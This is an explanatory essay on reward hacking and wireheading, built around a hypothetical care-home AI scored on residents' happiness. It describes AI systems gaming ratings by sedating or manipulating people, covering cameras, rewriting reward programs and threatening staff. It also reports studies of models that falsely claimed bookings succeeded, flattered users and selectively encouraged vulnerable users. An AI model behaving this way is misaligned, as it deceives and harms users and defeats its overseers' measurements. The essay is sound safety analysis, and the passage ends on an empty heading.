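
Researchers can detect cheating on a coding or grading task because they can compare the reward with another measure, such as extra tests on the program or a check of the arithmetic. In the care home, the happiness score is the best measure the designer has. If it rose from 0.65 to 0.95, she would need independent evidence, such as long conversations with residents, to find out whether their lives had improved.

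The researchers who ran the self-grading experiment suggest that inflation was worst on summaries because their quality is hard to define, which makes the reward for honest work uncertain and the sure reward for a high grade more attractive. If so, a reward for happiness would be especially prone to inflation, since even the people who label the examples disagree about what counts as happiness. But three tasks are too few to establish this, and the strict scoring of summaries may explain part of the difference.

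The tampering rates in these experiments don't predict how often a care-home system would tamper with its reward. The models tampered by writing text, such as a grade or a line of code, whereas a care-home system would also have cameras, staff and residents to influence. A model that never edits a reward program might still learn to avoid the nurse who gives low ratings, and one that always awards itself full marks might be unable to interfere with a camera.

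The designer could test her system by giving it an easy way to write to the stored file after training. If it wrote to the file, she would know it can tamper. If it left the file alone, it might care about the residents, or it might never have connected the file with its reward. It might also have recognised that it was being tested, which language models are increasingly able to do.

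## Changing people so that they are easier to satisfy

A system that doesn't tamper with the cameras, the programs or the stored file can still alter its happiness score by changing the residents. Their faces and answers produce the score, which should also track how their lives are going.

Hibbard gave up his happiness reward because he accepted, in September 2012, that even a machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would maximise its reinforcement by modifying them to be easier to satisfy. He called this an example of a general problem with reinforcement learning, which Marcus Hutter had described in a 2005 book and Daniel Dewey in a 2011 paper, *Learning What to Value*. If a machine can raise satisfaction either by improving people's lives or by altering the people, the reward gives it no reason to prefer improving their lives.

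Hibbard's emphasis on the long term makes this problem worse in one respect. A concert may raise a resident's satisfaction for a day or two, but a modification that raises it from 6 to 9 adds 3 points every day for the rest of her life. The more weight the machine gives to distant rewards, the more it gains from the modification.

### Four ways to raise a rating

One resident rates her life 4 out of 10 because her daughter visits only once a month. The designer hopes that the system will arrange more visits, but it could also get her rating up to 8 by changing her:

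| Method | What the system does | The resident afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating pleasure | Adds a mood-lifting drug to her tea | Feels cheerful, but still wants more visits |
| Lowering expectations | Tells her that most children visit twice a year | Thinks that once a month is generous |
| Changing desires | Fills her days with quiz shows | Cares about quizzes instead of visits |
| Influencing reports | Makes anyone who gives a low rating fill in a long form | Is as unhappy as before, but answers 8 |

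Influencing what she reports doesn't improve her life on any account of welfare, since only her answer changes. The other methods do improve it on some accounts. A hedonist would count the drug as a real gain, and would say the same of lower expectations or new desires if they left her feeling better. If welfare is life satisfaction, she is better off when she judges monthly visits more favorably, at least if the system told her the truth about other families.

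On the desire account, the drug doesn't make her better off, because her wish for more visits remains unfulfilled. Losing the wish doesn't either, since only fulfilled desires count. But every quiz she now wants to watch, and does watch, adds to the total.

The score can still be accurate after the drug, the lower expectations or the new desires. She really is cheerful, content or keen on quizzes, so a designer who checked the score against her mood would find nothing wrong with it.

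### Whose preferences count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a system whose actions can change a person's cognitive state as well as the world. That state includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluation, and the reward for each step depends on it. She may therefore score the same event differently before and after the change, whereas an ordinary reward function would score it the same way both times. The designer has to decide which of her scores to use.

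Two afternoons in the care home are enough to show why this matters. On each afternoon, the system can either leave a resident to read or turn on the television. With her original tastes, she scores an afternoon of reading at 5 and one of television at 2. One afternoon of television changes her, and from the next day she scores reading at 3 and television at 9. The total for each plan depends on which of her tastes the designer uses:

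| Plan | Her original tastes | Her tastes on each day | Her second-day tastes for both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, then read | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Read, then television | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Television, then read | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Television, then television | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 9 = 11 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

If the system uses her original tastes, it should let her read. If it scores each afternoon by her tastes that day, television gets 11 points and reading gets 10. If it scores both afternoons by her later tastes, television gets 18 and reading gets 10.

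If a reward scores each moment by the person's tastes at that moment, on the grounds that she is the one living through it, a system can gain by changing her tastes. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time use roughly this kind of reward. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further one at +100. Over three or more steps, the system gains by converting him.

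Longer plans strengthen this incentive. Over n afternoons, reading earns 5n and television earns 2 + 9(n − 1), so over 30 afternoons television leads 263 to 150. Even if she hated the first afternoon so much that it scored −100, television would be ahead after 28 afternoons. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and a change from one to the other can't be reversed. A system that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the person's long-run average reward is higher after it than it could be without it.

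A short planning horizon removes some of these incentives and creates others. A system that plans only one step ahead may recommend clickbait, because it doesn't account for disappointed users losing trust in its recommendations. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Optimizing for the person's original preferences can also fail. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one. A therapy chatbot that learned what a client wanted on the first day might go on encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the client would later have questioned. The system may even change someone to satisfy preferences that the change will destroy. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate it. A system that optimized for his original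 ambition would push him into that life and keep him there, even though it would score −10 per step under his new preferences.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The most cautious one allows a plan only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. If doing nothing leaves the resident to read, this objective rules out every plan with television, because her original tastes score each of them below 10. It would allow a better reading lamp, which both sets of tastes would welcome. In many of their examples, though, it allows only doing nothing. They conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be useful. They reach this conclusion while assuming that the system knows everyone's preferences and exactly how they change, which no real system does.

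### Changes that people endorse

The same table can describe a resident with depression if staying in bed replaces reading and a walking group replaces television. Before she joins the group, she scores a day in bed at 5 and a walk at 2. Afterwards, she scores them at 3 and 9. Many people who would have left the reader alone will want the system to intervene here, although the numbers are the same. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that a different story about the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable, so the mathematics alone may not be enough to identify the right objective.

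Treatment for depression can raise someone's mood, her expectations and her interest in other people, and it changes what she reports. Unlike the drug in the tea, it is normally something she knows about and agrees to. Her low score for the walking group may also have been a wrong prediction, since depression makes people pessimistic about what they would enjoy. And the treatment often restores interests she had before she became ill, so her earlier preferences support it.

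Whether someone agrees beforehand to being changed can't be the whole test of whether the change is acceptable, because a severely depressed person may refuse treatment and later be glad that someone persisted. Approval afterwards isn't enough either, since Bob the conspiracy theorist and the resident who has come to love television both approve of what happened to them.

People also adapt to hardship. A man who can no longer walk may stop missing his walks in the hills and take up chess, and we usually admire this. The resident who stopped caring about her daughter's visits has adapted too, and she may be just as content. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that shrink to fit a person's options. The important difference between the two cases is in the circumstances. Nobody could restore the man's ability to walk, but the system could have telephoned the daughter.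 A classifier that detects contentment from faces can't tell these cases apart, and rewarding a system for contentment gives it no incentive to distinguish them.

One useful test is whether the person would still endorse the change if she knew how it came about and what the alternatives were. The man who plays chess probably would. The resident might be furious to learn that the system had gradually made her want her daughter's company less because quiz shows were easier to arrange. But the test fails when the change has also altered the person's judgement. If Bob learned that a system had deliberately shown him conspiracy theories, he might thank it because he now believes them.

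Most of the methods in the first table can be acceptable when the person gives informed agreement. A patient in pain may ask for morphine, a surgeon may warn of a slow recovery so that the patient doesn't expect too much, and a smoker may ask for help to stop wanting cigarettes. Influencing reports is the exception, because even if a resident didn't mind being nudged into answering 8, the designer would still have a false number.

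### Learning what people want without steering the answer

A designer could let the system learn what the residents want while it works. The system can then engage in feedback tampering, which means influencing what people tell it so that it learns a reward that is easier to earn. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues illustrate this in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020) with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. The child can earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker", but only 1 if it is "doctor".

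When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning riggable. Learning is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever it does:

average reward function = P(banker) × R(banker) + P(doctor) × R(doctor)

Here, asking the mother gives an average of R(banker) and asking the father gives R(doctor), so the process is riggable. An agent in this position may do things that are bad for every goal it could have. If asking the mother lost the child one point, the child would still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1, even though the point is wasted whether the child becomes a banker or a doctor.

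Armstrong and colleagues tested such agents on a small grid, where an agent could visit either parent and then collect money (for a banker) or a stethoscope (for a doctor). Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. In one version, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asked, its reward remained an even mixture of the two goals, which made the money worth 5. The agent therefore avoided both parents and went straight for the money. It counted this as a reward of 4.9, but the money was worth nothing to a doctor. A care-home system could similarly avoid asking residents about television because it expected them to object.

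An agent cannot steer the average result of an unriggable learning process, but it may still be able to reverse what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black according to a coin toss and should try to win. Before the toss, it can change its goal to making its opponent win. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one it wants to win, so the average stays the same. The program makes the change because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

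They therefore define a stricter condition. Learning is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't change, and the agent merely finds out what those facts are:

P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | world) × P(world | history)

The sum runs over all the worlds the agent might be in. For example, if the child knows that the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals their shared answer. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

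**Direct learning** meets this condition by treating what people say as evidence about what they want. For example, a system starts with an estimate of 50% that a resident likes concerts. If she likes them, she will say yes 90% of the time, and if she doesn't, she will say yes out of politeness 20% of the time. A yes raises the estimate to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%, and a no lowers it to about 11%. If the system pressures her until she would say yes either way, her yes is no longer evidence that she likes concerts, so the estimate stays at 50%.

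This works only if the system interprets answers with the same model it uses to predict them. If the designer fixes the interpretation at 90% and 20%, and the system later learns that pressure always produces a yes, it can always raise the estimate to 82% by applying pressure. The model also has to be right about how people's answers relate to their wishes.

**Counterfactual rewards** are based on what people would have said if the system hadn't influenced them. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't change that reward. If the reward is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. But if the reward is what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing a new message, because that message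 isn't evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

The care-home system could use the wishes that residents would have expressed to an interviewer if nobody had installed it. This requires a good estimate of what they would have said. It also gives the wrong answer if the system changes people's wishes for the better, for example by introducing a lonely resident to someone who becomes a close friend. In the grid experiments, the counterfactual agent used the answer the mother would have given if it had gone to her, and Armstrong and colleagues treated her answer as the correct one. The designer of a real system would need to justify treating the counterfactual answer as correct.

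They acknowledge two other limits. A process that lets people change the reward while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to settle a great deal in advance, which is a serious drawback if her first attempt is likely to be wrong. And if the system should learn by "asking a parent", someone has to define both "asking" and "parent", which is the symbol grounding problem again.

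Uninfluenceable learning also doesn't solve Hibbard's problem by itself. His reward was already fixed as people's life satisfaction, so the machine couldn't influence how it was defined, but it would still have altered people to make them easier to satisfy. To prevent this, the system has to learn what people want to happen to them, including how they do and don't want to be changed.

### Training models on users' approval

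Developers of language models collect approval on a large scale through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns from such feedback. They used simulated users, partly because training on real users would have been unethical in the situations they chose. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly trained it on conversations with high and low ratings.

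The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training in all four settings. When a ticket-booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and gave worse ratings when it admitted one. It encouraged people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence. When users were unsure about doing something harmful, it left out the risks, which made them more likely to do it. It also agreed with extreme political opinions.

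In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users vulnerable, meaning that these users rewarded the model for encouraging them. The other 98% preferred sound advice. The model learned to recognise the vulnerable users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while advising everyone else properly. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would see about one vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

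The obvious fixes worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

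These results depend on how another language model imitates users, and Williams and colleagues describe the risky-choices setting as unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training over longer conversations was too unstable to produce clear increases in harm. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to exploit people's ratings, but it doesn't show a model changing anyone's lasting desires.

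A milder version of the problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

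OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and trusted the positive results. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's earlier explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI released several changes at once, including some to the model's use of memory, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The user test is clearer evidence of the problem, because it relied on users' approval to check a model that had learned to seek approval.

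Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to rate 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They rated the conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that the user would come to believe something false, hand over moral judgements to Claude, or let Claude make personal decisions. The most common severe risk was false belief, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In one pattern, Claude confirmed users' claims that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

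Sharma and colleagues compared these risks with approval in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was also above average when there were signs that users had actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, often because they had expressed regret. Some people who had sent messages that Claude drafted later wrote that "it wasn't me". Users can therefore give low ratings for harms they notice, but people who have come to believe something false usually don't know it.

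This is weaker evidence about welfare than it may seem. A risky conversation isn't necessarily harmful, and someone who asks for help with a difficult message may be right to be grateful. Only some users give ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of the preference models that Anthropic uses as a reward in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so the preference model neither strongly favored nor discouraged them.

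### Asking people later

One fix is to collect ratings after people have seen the results. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, a simulated customer with a requirement talked to a chatbot that could see all the product details, then chose among three products. Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when a suitable one was available for $400 scored 0.8.

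When the chatbot trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the true score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to raise people's hopes, for example by claiming that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three did. Liang and colleagues then had a language model simulate what happened after the purchase and showed the result to the rater, which was also a language model. When the chatbot trained on these later ratings, satisfaction and the true score both rose. Describing a product more favourably can't improve the simulated outcome, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. Liang and colleagues also report that people in an online study got better results from the chatbot trained this way and were more satisfied with it.

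Immediate and later judgements often differ outside simulations too. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reports that people's first ratings of a language model's advice often didn't match what they thought after acting on it. People may first give high ratings to fluent and coherent writing because they notice those qualities at once, whereas they find out later how useful the advice is. *Position* (2026) recommends measuring regret and progress towards the user's goals, and letting users choose how far a model may challenge them.

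Later ratings would expose the failed booking and the television without 8K, because people eventually find out the truth whatever they have been told. They would also expose a drug that had worn off. They are much less useful against changed desires. A resident who has learned to love television will rate it highly next week and next year, and in the two-afternoon example, television has its biggest lead, 18 to 10, when judged by her later tastes. If interviewed before the system arrived, she would have said that she preferred to read, but the depressed resident would have said that she preferred to stay in bed.

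## Why the failures are hard to tell apart

The designer of the care home's system returns from a two-week holiday to find that the average happiness score has risen from 0.65 to 0.95. The residents are smiling in almost every image. But a nurse mentions that most of them now doze through the afternoon, because the system recommended a new sedative. Two descriptions fit everything that happened. One is that the designer defined happiness badly, since her definition covers drugged smiles. The other is that the system took control of her measurement, since it found a way to set the faces that the cameras record.

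Armstrong made his remark about overlapping failures in a footnote, without arguing for it separately. A reader has to piece the argument together from what he wrote in 2019. It has four premises:

1. The training data fit both the reward function that the designer had in mind and whatever the reward equipment produces later.
2. Whether an act is wireheading depends on the intended goal.
3. The edge of a measurement channel is a matter of degree.
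4. Securing one link in the channel moves the problem to the next link.

### The reward box

Armstrong imagined a box that takes in observations and puts out a reward in the form of a voltage. Throughout training, the box runs the same program. An agent that has learned from this box could go on to maximise either of two totals:

original function: P₀(o₁) + P₀(o₂) + P₀(o₃) + …

box output: P₁(o₁) + P₂(o₂) + P₃(o₃) + …

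Here o₁, o₂ and so on are the observations at each step after training. P₀ is the program that ran during training, and P₁, P₂ and so on are the programs the box runs later. In a year the care-home system receives 525,600 rewards, one a minute, and every one is consistent with both totals as long as nobody changes the program. If the system then installs a program that always returns 1 while the residents average 0.6, the original function gives 0.6 for that minute and the box gives 1.

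Most people would call the original function the true reward and the box's output the wireheaded one. Armstrong regarded this as a judgement that people add. If the engineers wanted a high voltage to power another device, an agent that rewired the box to give more voltage would be doing its job, and the old program would only be a record of how the box was first built. The year of data would be the same whether the engineers wanted the high voltage or the original function.

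More data of the same kind wouldn't help, just as more videos of happy people wouldn't show whether the reward was for happy people or for the videos. Different data might help. Armstrong suggested unplugging the box for part of the training and giving the rewards by hand, or altering the box while still rewarding the agent according to the original function. An agent that aimed at the box's output would then do badly. This settles one ambiguity that the designer has thought of, but she would have to settle many others, such as whether a reward still counts if it arrives by letter three weeks later.

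### The inspector and the button

*Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (Armstrong, 2019) describes an AI system whose reward depends on whether a human tester presses a button. The tester is supposed to press it when the system behaves well, but the system tricks the tester into pressing it, which looks like a plain case of wireheading. However, if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers want the button pressed so that the inspector will go away, then the same program is doing exactly what they wanted when it tricks the inspector.

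One reader proposed a definition of wireheading that doesn't refer to anyone's goals, in which a system wireheads when it modifies itself so that its reward stays at the maximum whatever happens in the outside world. Armstrong thought a definition like this might work, but only with the extra assumption that people didn't want the reward to be at its maximum. The reward function is part of the world too, and someone could want it to be maximized in this way.

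Another reader, Gordon Seidoh Worley, applied the point to people. He wrote that taking heroin feels to the user like getting what he wants, and looks like wireheading only to someone who judges his values. Armstrong mostly agreed, but noted that addicts may at other times prefer not to have the drug. As a milder example, he said he had followed the news even though he knew before, during and after that he didn't want to. A person's own goals can therefore be the standard for judging whether he is wireheading, even while he acts against them.

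*Reward button alignment* describes a design in which the developers want the system to desire presses of its reward button. They expect this to be easier to train than a desire to be helpful, because a press is a conspicuous event that comes just before every reward. A system that works for presses therefore has the goal its developers intended. It could still fail them by getting presses in ways they didn't plan, such as forcing someone's hand onto the button, so the design also assumes good security around the button and the people near it.

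None of this by itself makes wireheading vague. Whether a footballer has scored an own goal depends on which team he plays for, but spectators still recognise one easily. Similarly, once the designer says she wants the residents to have good lives, a system that writes 1s into its file has plainly wireheaded. But she may be unable to say what a good life is. If she can't decide whether drugged pleasure would count, she can't decide whether the sedative was a failure of definition, a manipulated measurement or a success. The second premise therefore has more force for a reward based on happiness than for one based on counting diamonds.

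### Barometers and domes

*Defining AI wireheading* (Armstrong, 2019) later proposed defining wireheading as an agent manipulating a narrow measurement channel instead of moving towards the goal people intended the channel to measure, with the result that the channel stops measuring that goal. The goal may be implicit. "Narrow" means that the channel is much smaller than the thing it measures.

The definition doesn't require the agent to have a reward signal. Hibbard had pointed out in 2013 that the comparison with Olds and Milner's rats is exact only for agents that have one. Armstrong's measurement channel can be a wire, an instrument or a person.

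His main example is a system that controls the weather and gets a reward for raising air pressure. He counts each of these acts as wireheading:

- rewriting its internal reward counter
- altering the wire that leads into the counter
- threatening the people who decide what signal to put on the wire
- setting all the world's barometers to read high
- building a small dome around each barometer and pumping in air

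The system could also fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide. This would be a disaster for people who wanted better weather, but Armstrong didn't think it was clearly wireheading, because the system would be changing something as large as what it was supposed to change.

Armstrong also doesn't count teaching to the test as wireheading. The teachers aim at the scores, but they do so by drilling pupils in skills and having them memorise facts, which teachers would do anyway. Teaching to the test and wireheading are both examples of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide once someone aims at it. Armstrong holds that all wireheading falls under this law, but that much of what falls under it isn't wireheading.

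He was less sure about CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which a program learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. He argued that this probably wasn't wireheading, because the game involves little besides steering and hitting targets, so the program was doing roughly what it was meant to do in an unusual way. He would have been more willing to call it wireheading if a program had found a similar loop in SimCity, a game about running a city. The score there is supposed to reflect taxes, population, amenities and much else, and the loop would be tiny by comparison. Whether the same behaviour is wireheading can therefore depend on how much else the score is supposed to measure.

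The small domes show that there is no sharp line between manipulating the barometers and changing the weather. If the system makes the domes bigger, they eventually merge, until a single dome encloses the Earth. The system has then raised the air pressure everywhere, as its designers asked.

Something similar could happen in the care home. Suppose the classifier scores one image a minute, and the system plays a resident's favourite song for one second just before each image. She smiles for the camera and is miserable for the other 59 seconds. If the system plays the song for ten seconds, then thirty, then the whole minute, she enjoys music all afternoon, which is close to what the designer wanted. As the song gets longer, the system goes from staging the images to making her happy, with no clear point where one becomes the other.

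A reader of Armstrong's article objected that the growing domes don't create a real paradox. An agent's best plan can change abruptly when its goal changes slightly, and there may be no reasonably simple goal that would lead it to build medium-sized domes. A system that aims at the readings would build small domes, and one that aims at the planet's air pressure would build a single large one. This is a good reply if the question is what goal a system has. But practical limits can also produce intermediate behavior. If the song lifts the resident's mood for twenty seconds, even a system that aims only at the image will give her twenty good seconds in every minute, and an observer can't tell its goal from those seconds alone.

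### From one link to the next

The designer now tries to stop the tampering. When she locks the stored file, the system rewrites the averaging program. She then redesigns the system to judge its plans by its current program, and it arranges for a photograph of smiling faces to hang over the lens. After she bases the reward on what the system believes about the residents, it leaves the cameras alone and recommends the sedative. By the earlier definitions, the failure has changed from reward function tampering to input tampering and then to a mis-defined term. It changed because the system always looks for the easiest way to a high score, and each repair made a different way the easiest.

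Armstrong reached the same point by considering his reward box. An agent with the original function built in has no reason to alter the box, but it still has a reason to control the function's inputs. He proposed extending the protected boundary into the world by having the agent represent its reward in terms of features such as humans, coffee cups and bins. If a person drenched in hot coffee fell into a bin, the agent would have to interpret the event as that, and not as a movement of atoms or of electrons in its own circuits.

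The agent would need to know where these features begin and end. Armstrong suggested teaching it with examples: a human hand covered in coffee is still a human hand, but a hand long detached from its owner isn't even partly a human being. The agent could also ask people, whose answers he thought would be more consistent on such questions than on questions of value.

All of this is work on definitions and grounding, so a designer who sets out only to prevent wireheading still has to settle what "human" covers and how the system recognises one, at least if she wants to protect more than the equipment. This is the most persuasive part of the argument because it doesn't depend on borderline cases.

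### What a decision model leaves out

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process. It lists the states of the world, the actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each state. This list alone isn't enough to identify what Everitt and colleagues call reward function tampering.

In a grid world of rocks and diamonds, stepping on a certain tile changes the reward for each diamond in the goal area from −1 to +1. A standard decision process can treat this setting as part of the state of the world. A goal area with one diamond is then worth −1 with the setting off and +1 with it on, so stepping on the tile is a sensible move towards a better state. If the tile instead switched on a machine that polished worthless diamonds into valuable ones, the states, actions and rewards could be identical, and stepping on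 the tile would be good work. It counts as tampering in the original grid because the designer has said that the tile belongs to the reward function and that the agent should keep off it.

The photograph over the lens raises a similar difficulty. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relation to the complete state of the world hasn't changed. Its relation to the residents' faces has changed, but somebody has to specify that the faces are what matter.

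Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had earlier put several failures into a single model. Their examples include the boat race, an agent that hijacks its reward channel, and a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In the model, each state s has a true reward and an observed reward:

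observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s))

C_s is the corruption function for state s. It leaves the true reward unchanged in an uncorrupted state and turns any true reward into 1 in the shower. The function doesn't record why the reward was corrupted, so a bad definition, a wet sensor and a hijacked wire can all look the same.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best agent that knows which world it is in. The paper's "no free lunch" theorem assumes that rewards are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Under these assumptions, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the greatest worst-case regret any agent could have.

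The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, the true reward of every state is 1 minus what it was, and the corruption function changes so that the agent still observes the same number. For example, an afternoon that scores 0.9 may really be worth 0.9. In the mirror world it is worth 0.1, and the corruption function turns the 0.1 into 0.9. Since the agent observes the same things in both worlds, it behaves the same way in both.

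Suppose the best plan earns 90 in true reward over 100 minutes and the worst earns 10. Each plan's true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100, so the best and worst totals in the mirror world are also 90 and 10. An agent that earns 70 in the original world earns 30 in the mirror world, so its regrets are 20 and 60. Any agent's two regrets add up to 80, so at least one of them is 40 or more. If no pair of worlds has a wider gap between the best and worst plans, the greatest possible regret is 80, and every agent has at least half that regret in one of the two worlds.

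The result isn't surprising, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, because if every kind of corruption is possible, the observed reward carries no information about the true one. The designer of a care home knows much more than that, since she can be fairly sure that her cameras don't record every misery as joy and every joy as misery. The theorem is also about earning true reward rather than identifying failures. But it shows that no one can tell from the system's own record of rewards whether a score was corrupted without adding an outside assumption.

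### Four outcomes in the care home

The table gives four ways the happiness score might rise. A classifier's weights are the numbers inside it that determine how it turns an image into a score.

| Outcome | What the system changed | If the goal is good lives | If the goal is something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedated residents smile all day | The residents | Mis-defined term: "happy" covers drugged smiles | Success, if the goal is pleasure and the drug produces it |
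| A photograph of smiling faces hangs in front of a camera | The camera image | Input tampering | Success, if the goal is to keep residents' faces out of recordings |
| The classifier has different weights | How an image becomes a score | Reward function tampering | Success, if the goal is a better classifier and the designer wanted it retrained |
| Staff relabel video clips under pressure | The feedback that trains the classifier | Feedback tampering | Partial success, if the goal is accurate labels and the old ones were wrong |

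For the sedated residents, the diagnosis also depends on what the drug does. If it gives them real pleasure, the system has produced human wireheading, and a designer who wanted good lives will blame her definition. If it only relaxes their faces into smiles, a hedonist has no more reason to be satisfied than anyone else. In that case the system has manipulated a small thing, the residents' faces, that was supposed to indicate something much larger, which fits Armstrong's definition of machine wireheading. The two cases would look alike to an observer across the room. A related doubt arises when a system changes what residents want, because the score may be accurate while people still disagree about the goal.

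The system might have hung the photograph as decoration. If the classifier then mistook the faces in it for residents, the failure was an ungrounded term, "resident", and not tampering. The image and the score would be the same as in a deliberate deception. To tell the two apart, the designer could check whether the system also hangs pictures outside the cameras' view.

A change to the classifier's weights may improve its definition of happiness, for instance by letting it recognise that a resident with Parkinson's disease is content although he doesn't smile. A change that gives an empty room a score of 1 makes that definition useless. Many changes would be harder to judge. One that scores all quiet residents a little higher raises the reward, but it may also be correct. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition of tampering, even a correct change counts if the designer assumed that the system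 would leave the classifier alone.

In the case of the relabelled clips, the designer may want both accurate labels and fair treatment of the people who provide them. Suppose a nurse has been marking every quiet resident "unhappy", and the system hints that she will lose her weekend shifts unless she changes the labels. The new labels may be more accurate than the old ones, in which case the system has served the goal if accuracy was all it included. But the threat still wrongs the nurse, and a designer who had thought about it would have included her treatment in the goal.

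### Attempts at a sharper line

In a comment on *Defining AI wireheading*, Tom Everitt wrote that he had moved away from the word "wireheading". He preferred the division between gaming and tampering described earlier, and sorted tampering by which part of the reward process the agent modified. He argued that people can tell fairly well what "reward function tampering" means without looking it up. He thought that Armstrong's wireheading would, in these terms, be tampering with the measurement of the goal.

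His categories handle some of the borderline cases better. A program that found a scoring loop in SimCity would be gaming its reward, just like the one in the boat race, because neither has modified its reward process. The size of the rest of the game no longer matters. But the designer still has to say which parts of the world make up the reward process and which changes to them she would accept. Input tampering also still counts as both gaming and tampering.

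Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about AI alignment, thought this fuzziness was a reason to pay less attention to wireheading. He described wireheading as a fuzzy part of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the stated objective but not its purpose. It didn't seem to him distinctive enough for a solution to cover all of it without also solving the rest of specification gaming. He made an exception for particular kinds with clear features, such as reward tampering, though he didn't expect these to be the major sources of AI risk. The tampering remedies described earlier fit this view quite well, since they leave open how to specify a good reward.

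A more ambitious reply would base the distinction between earning a reward and faking one on the nature of reward itself. In a 2026 presentation about how minds learn values, de Font Reaulx compared reward with perception. The signal from the retina changes our estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the distance, not the signal. Similarly, a reward would be evidence about value, and a manufactured reward would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. On this view the distinction is principled, because only a faked reward misleads.

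This may well be the right way to think about what wireheading is, but it is less useful for finding out whether wireheading has happened. The 2017 paper considers an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true reward, and shows that in some worlds it does almost as badly as possible, even when few states are corrupt and many offer high true rewards. In a world with n states, its average regret can reach 1 − 1/n out of a maximum of 1, which is 0.96 for 25 states. If the agent can't learn which states are corrupt, it settles on the observed reward that it considers the best sign of true reward, and that reward may come from a corrupt state.

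### Changing one link at a time

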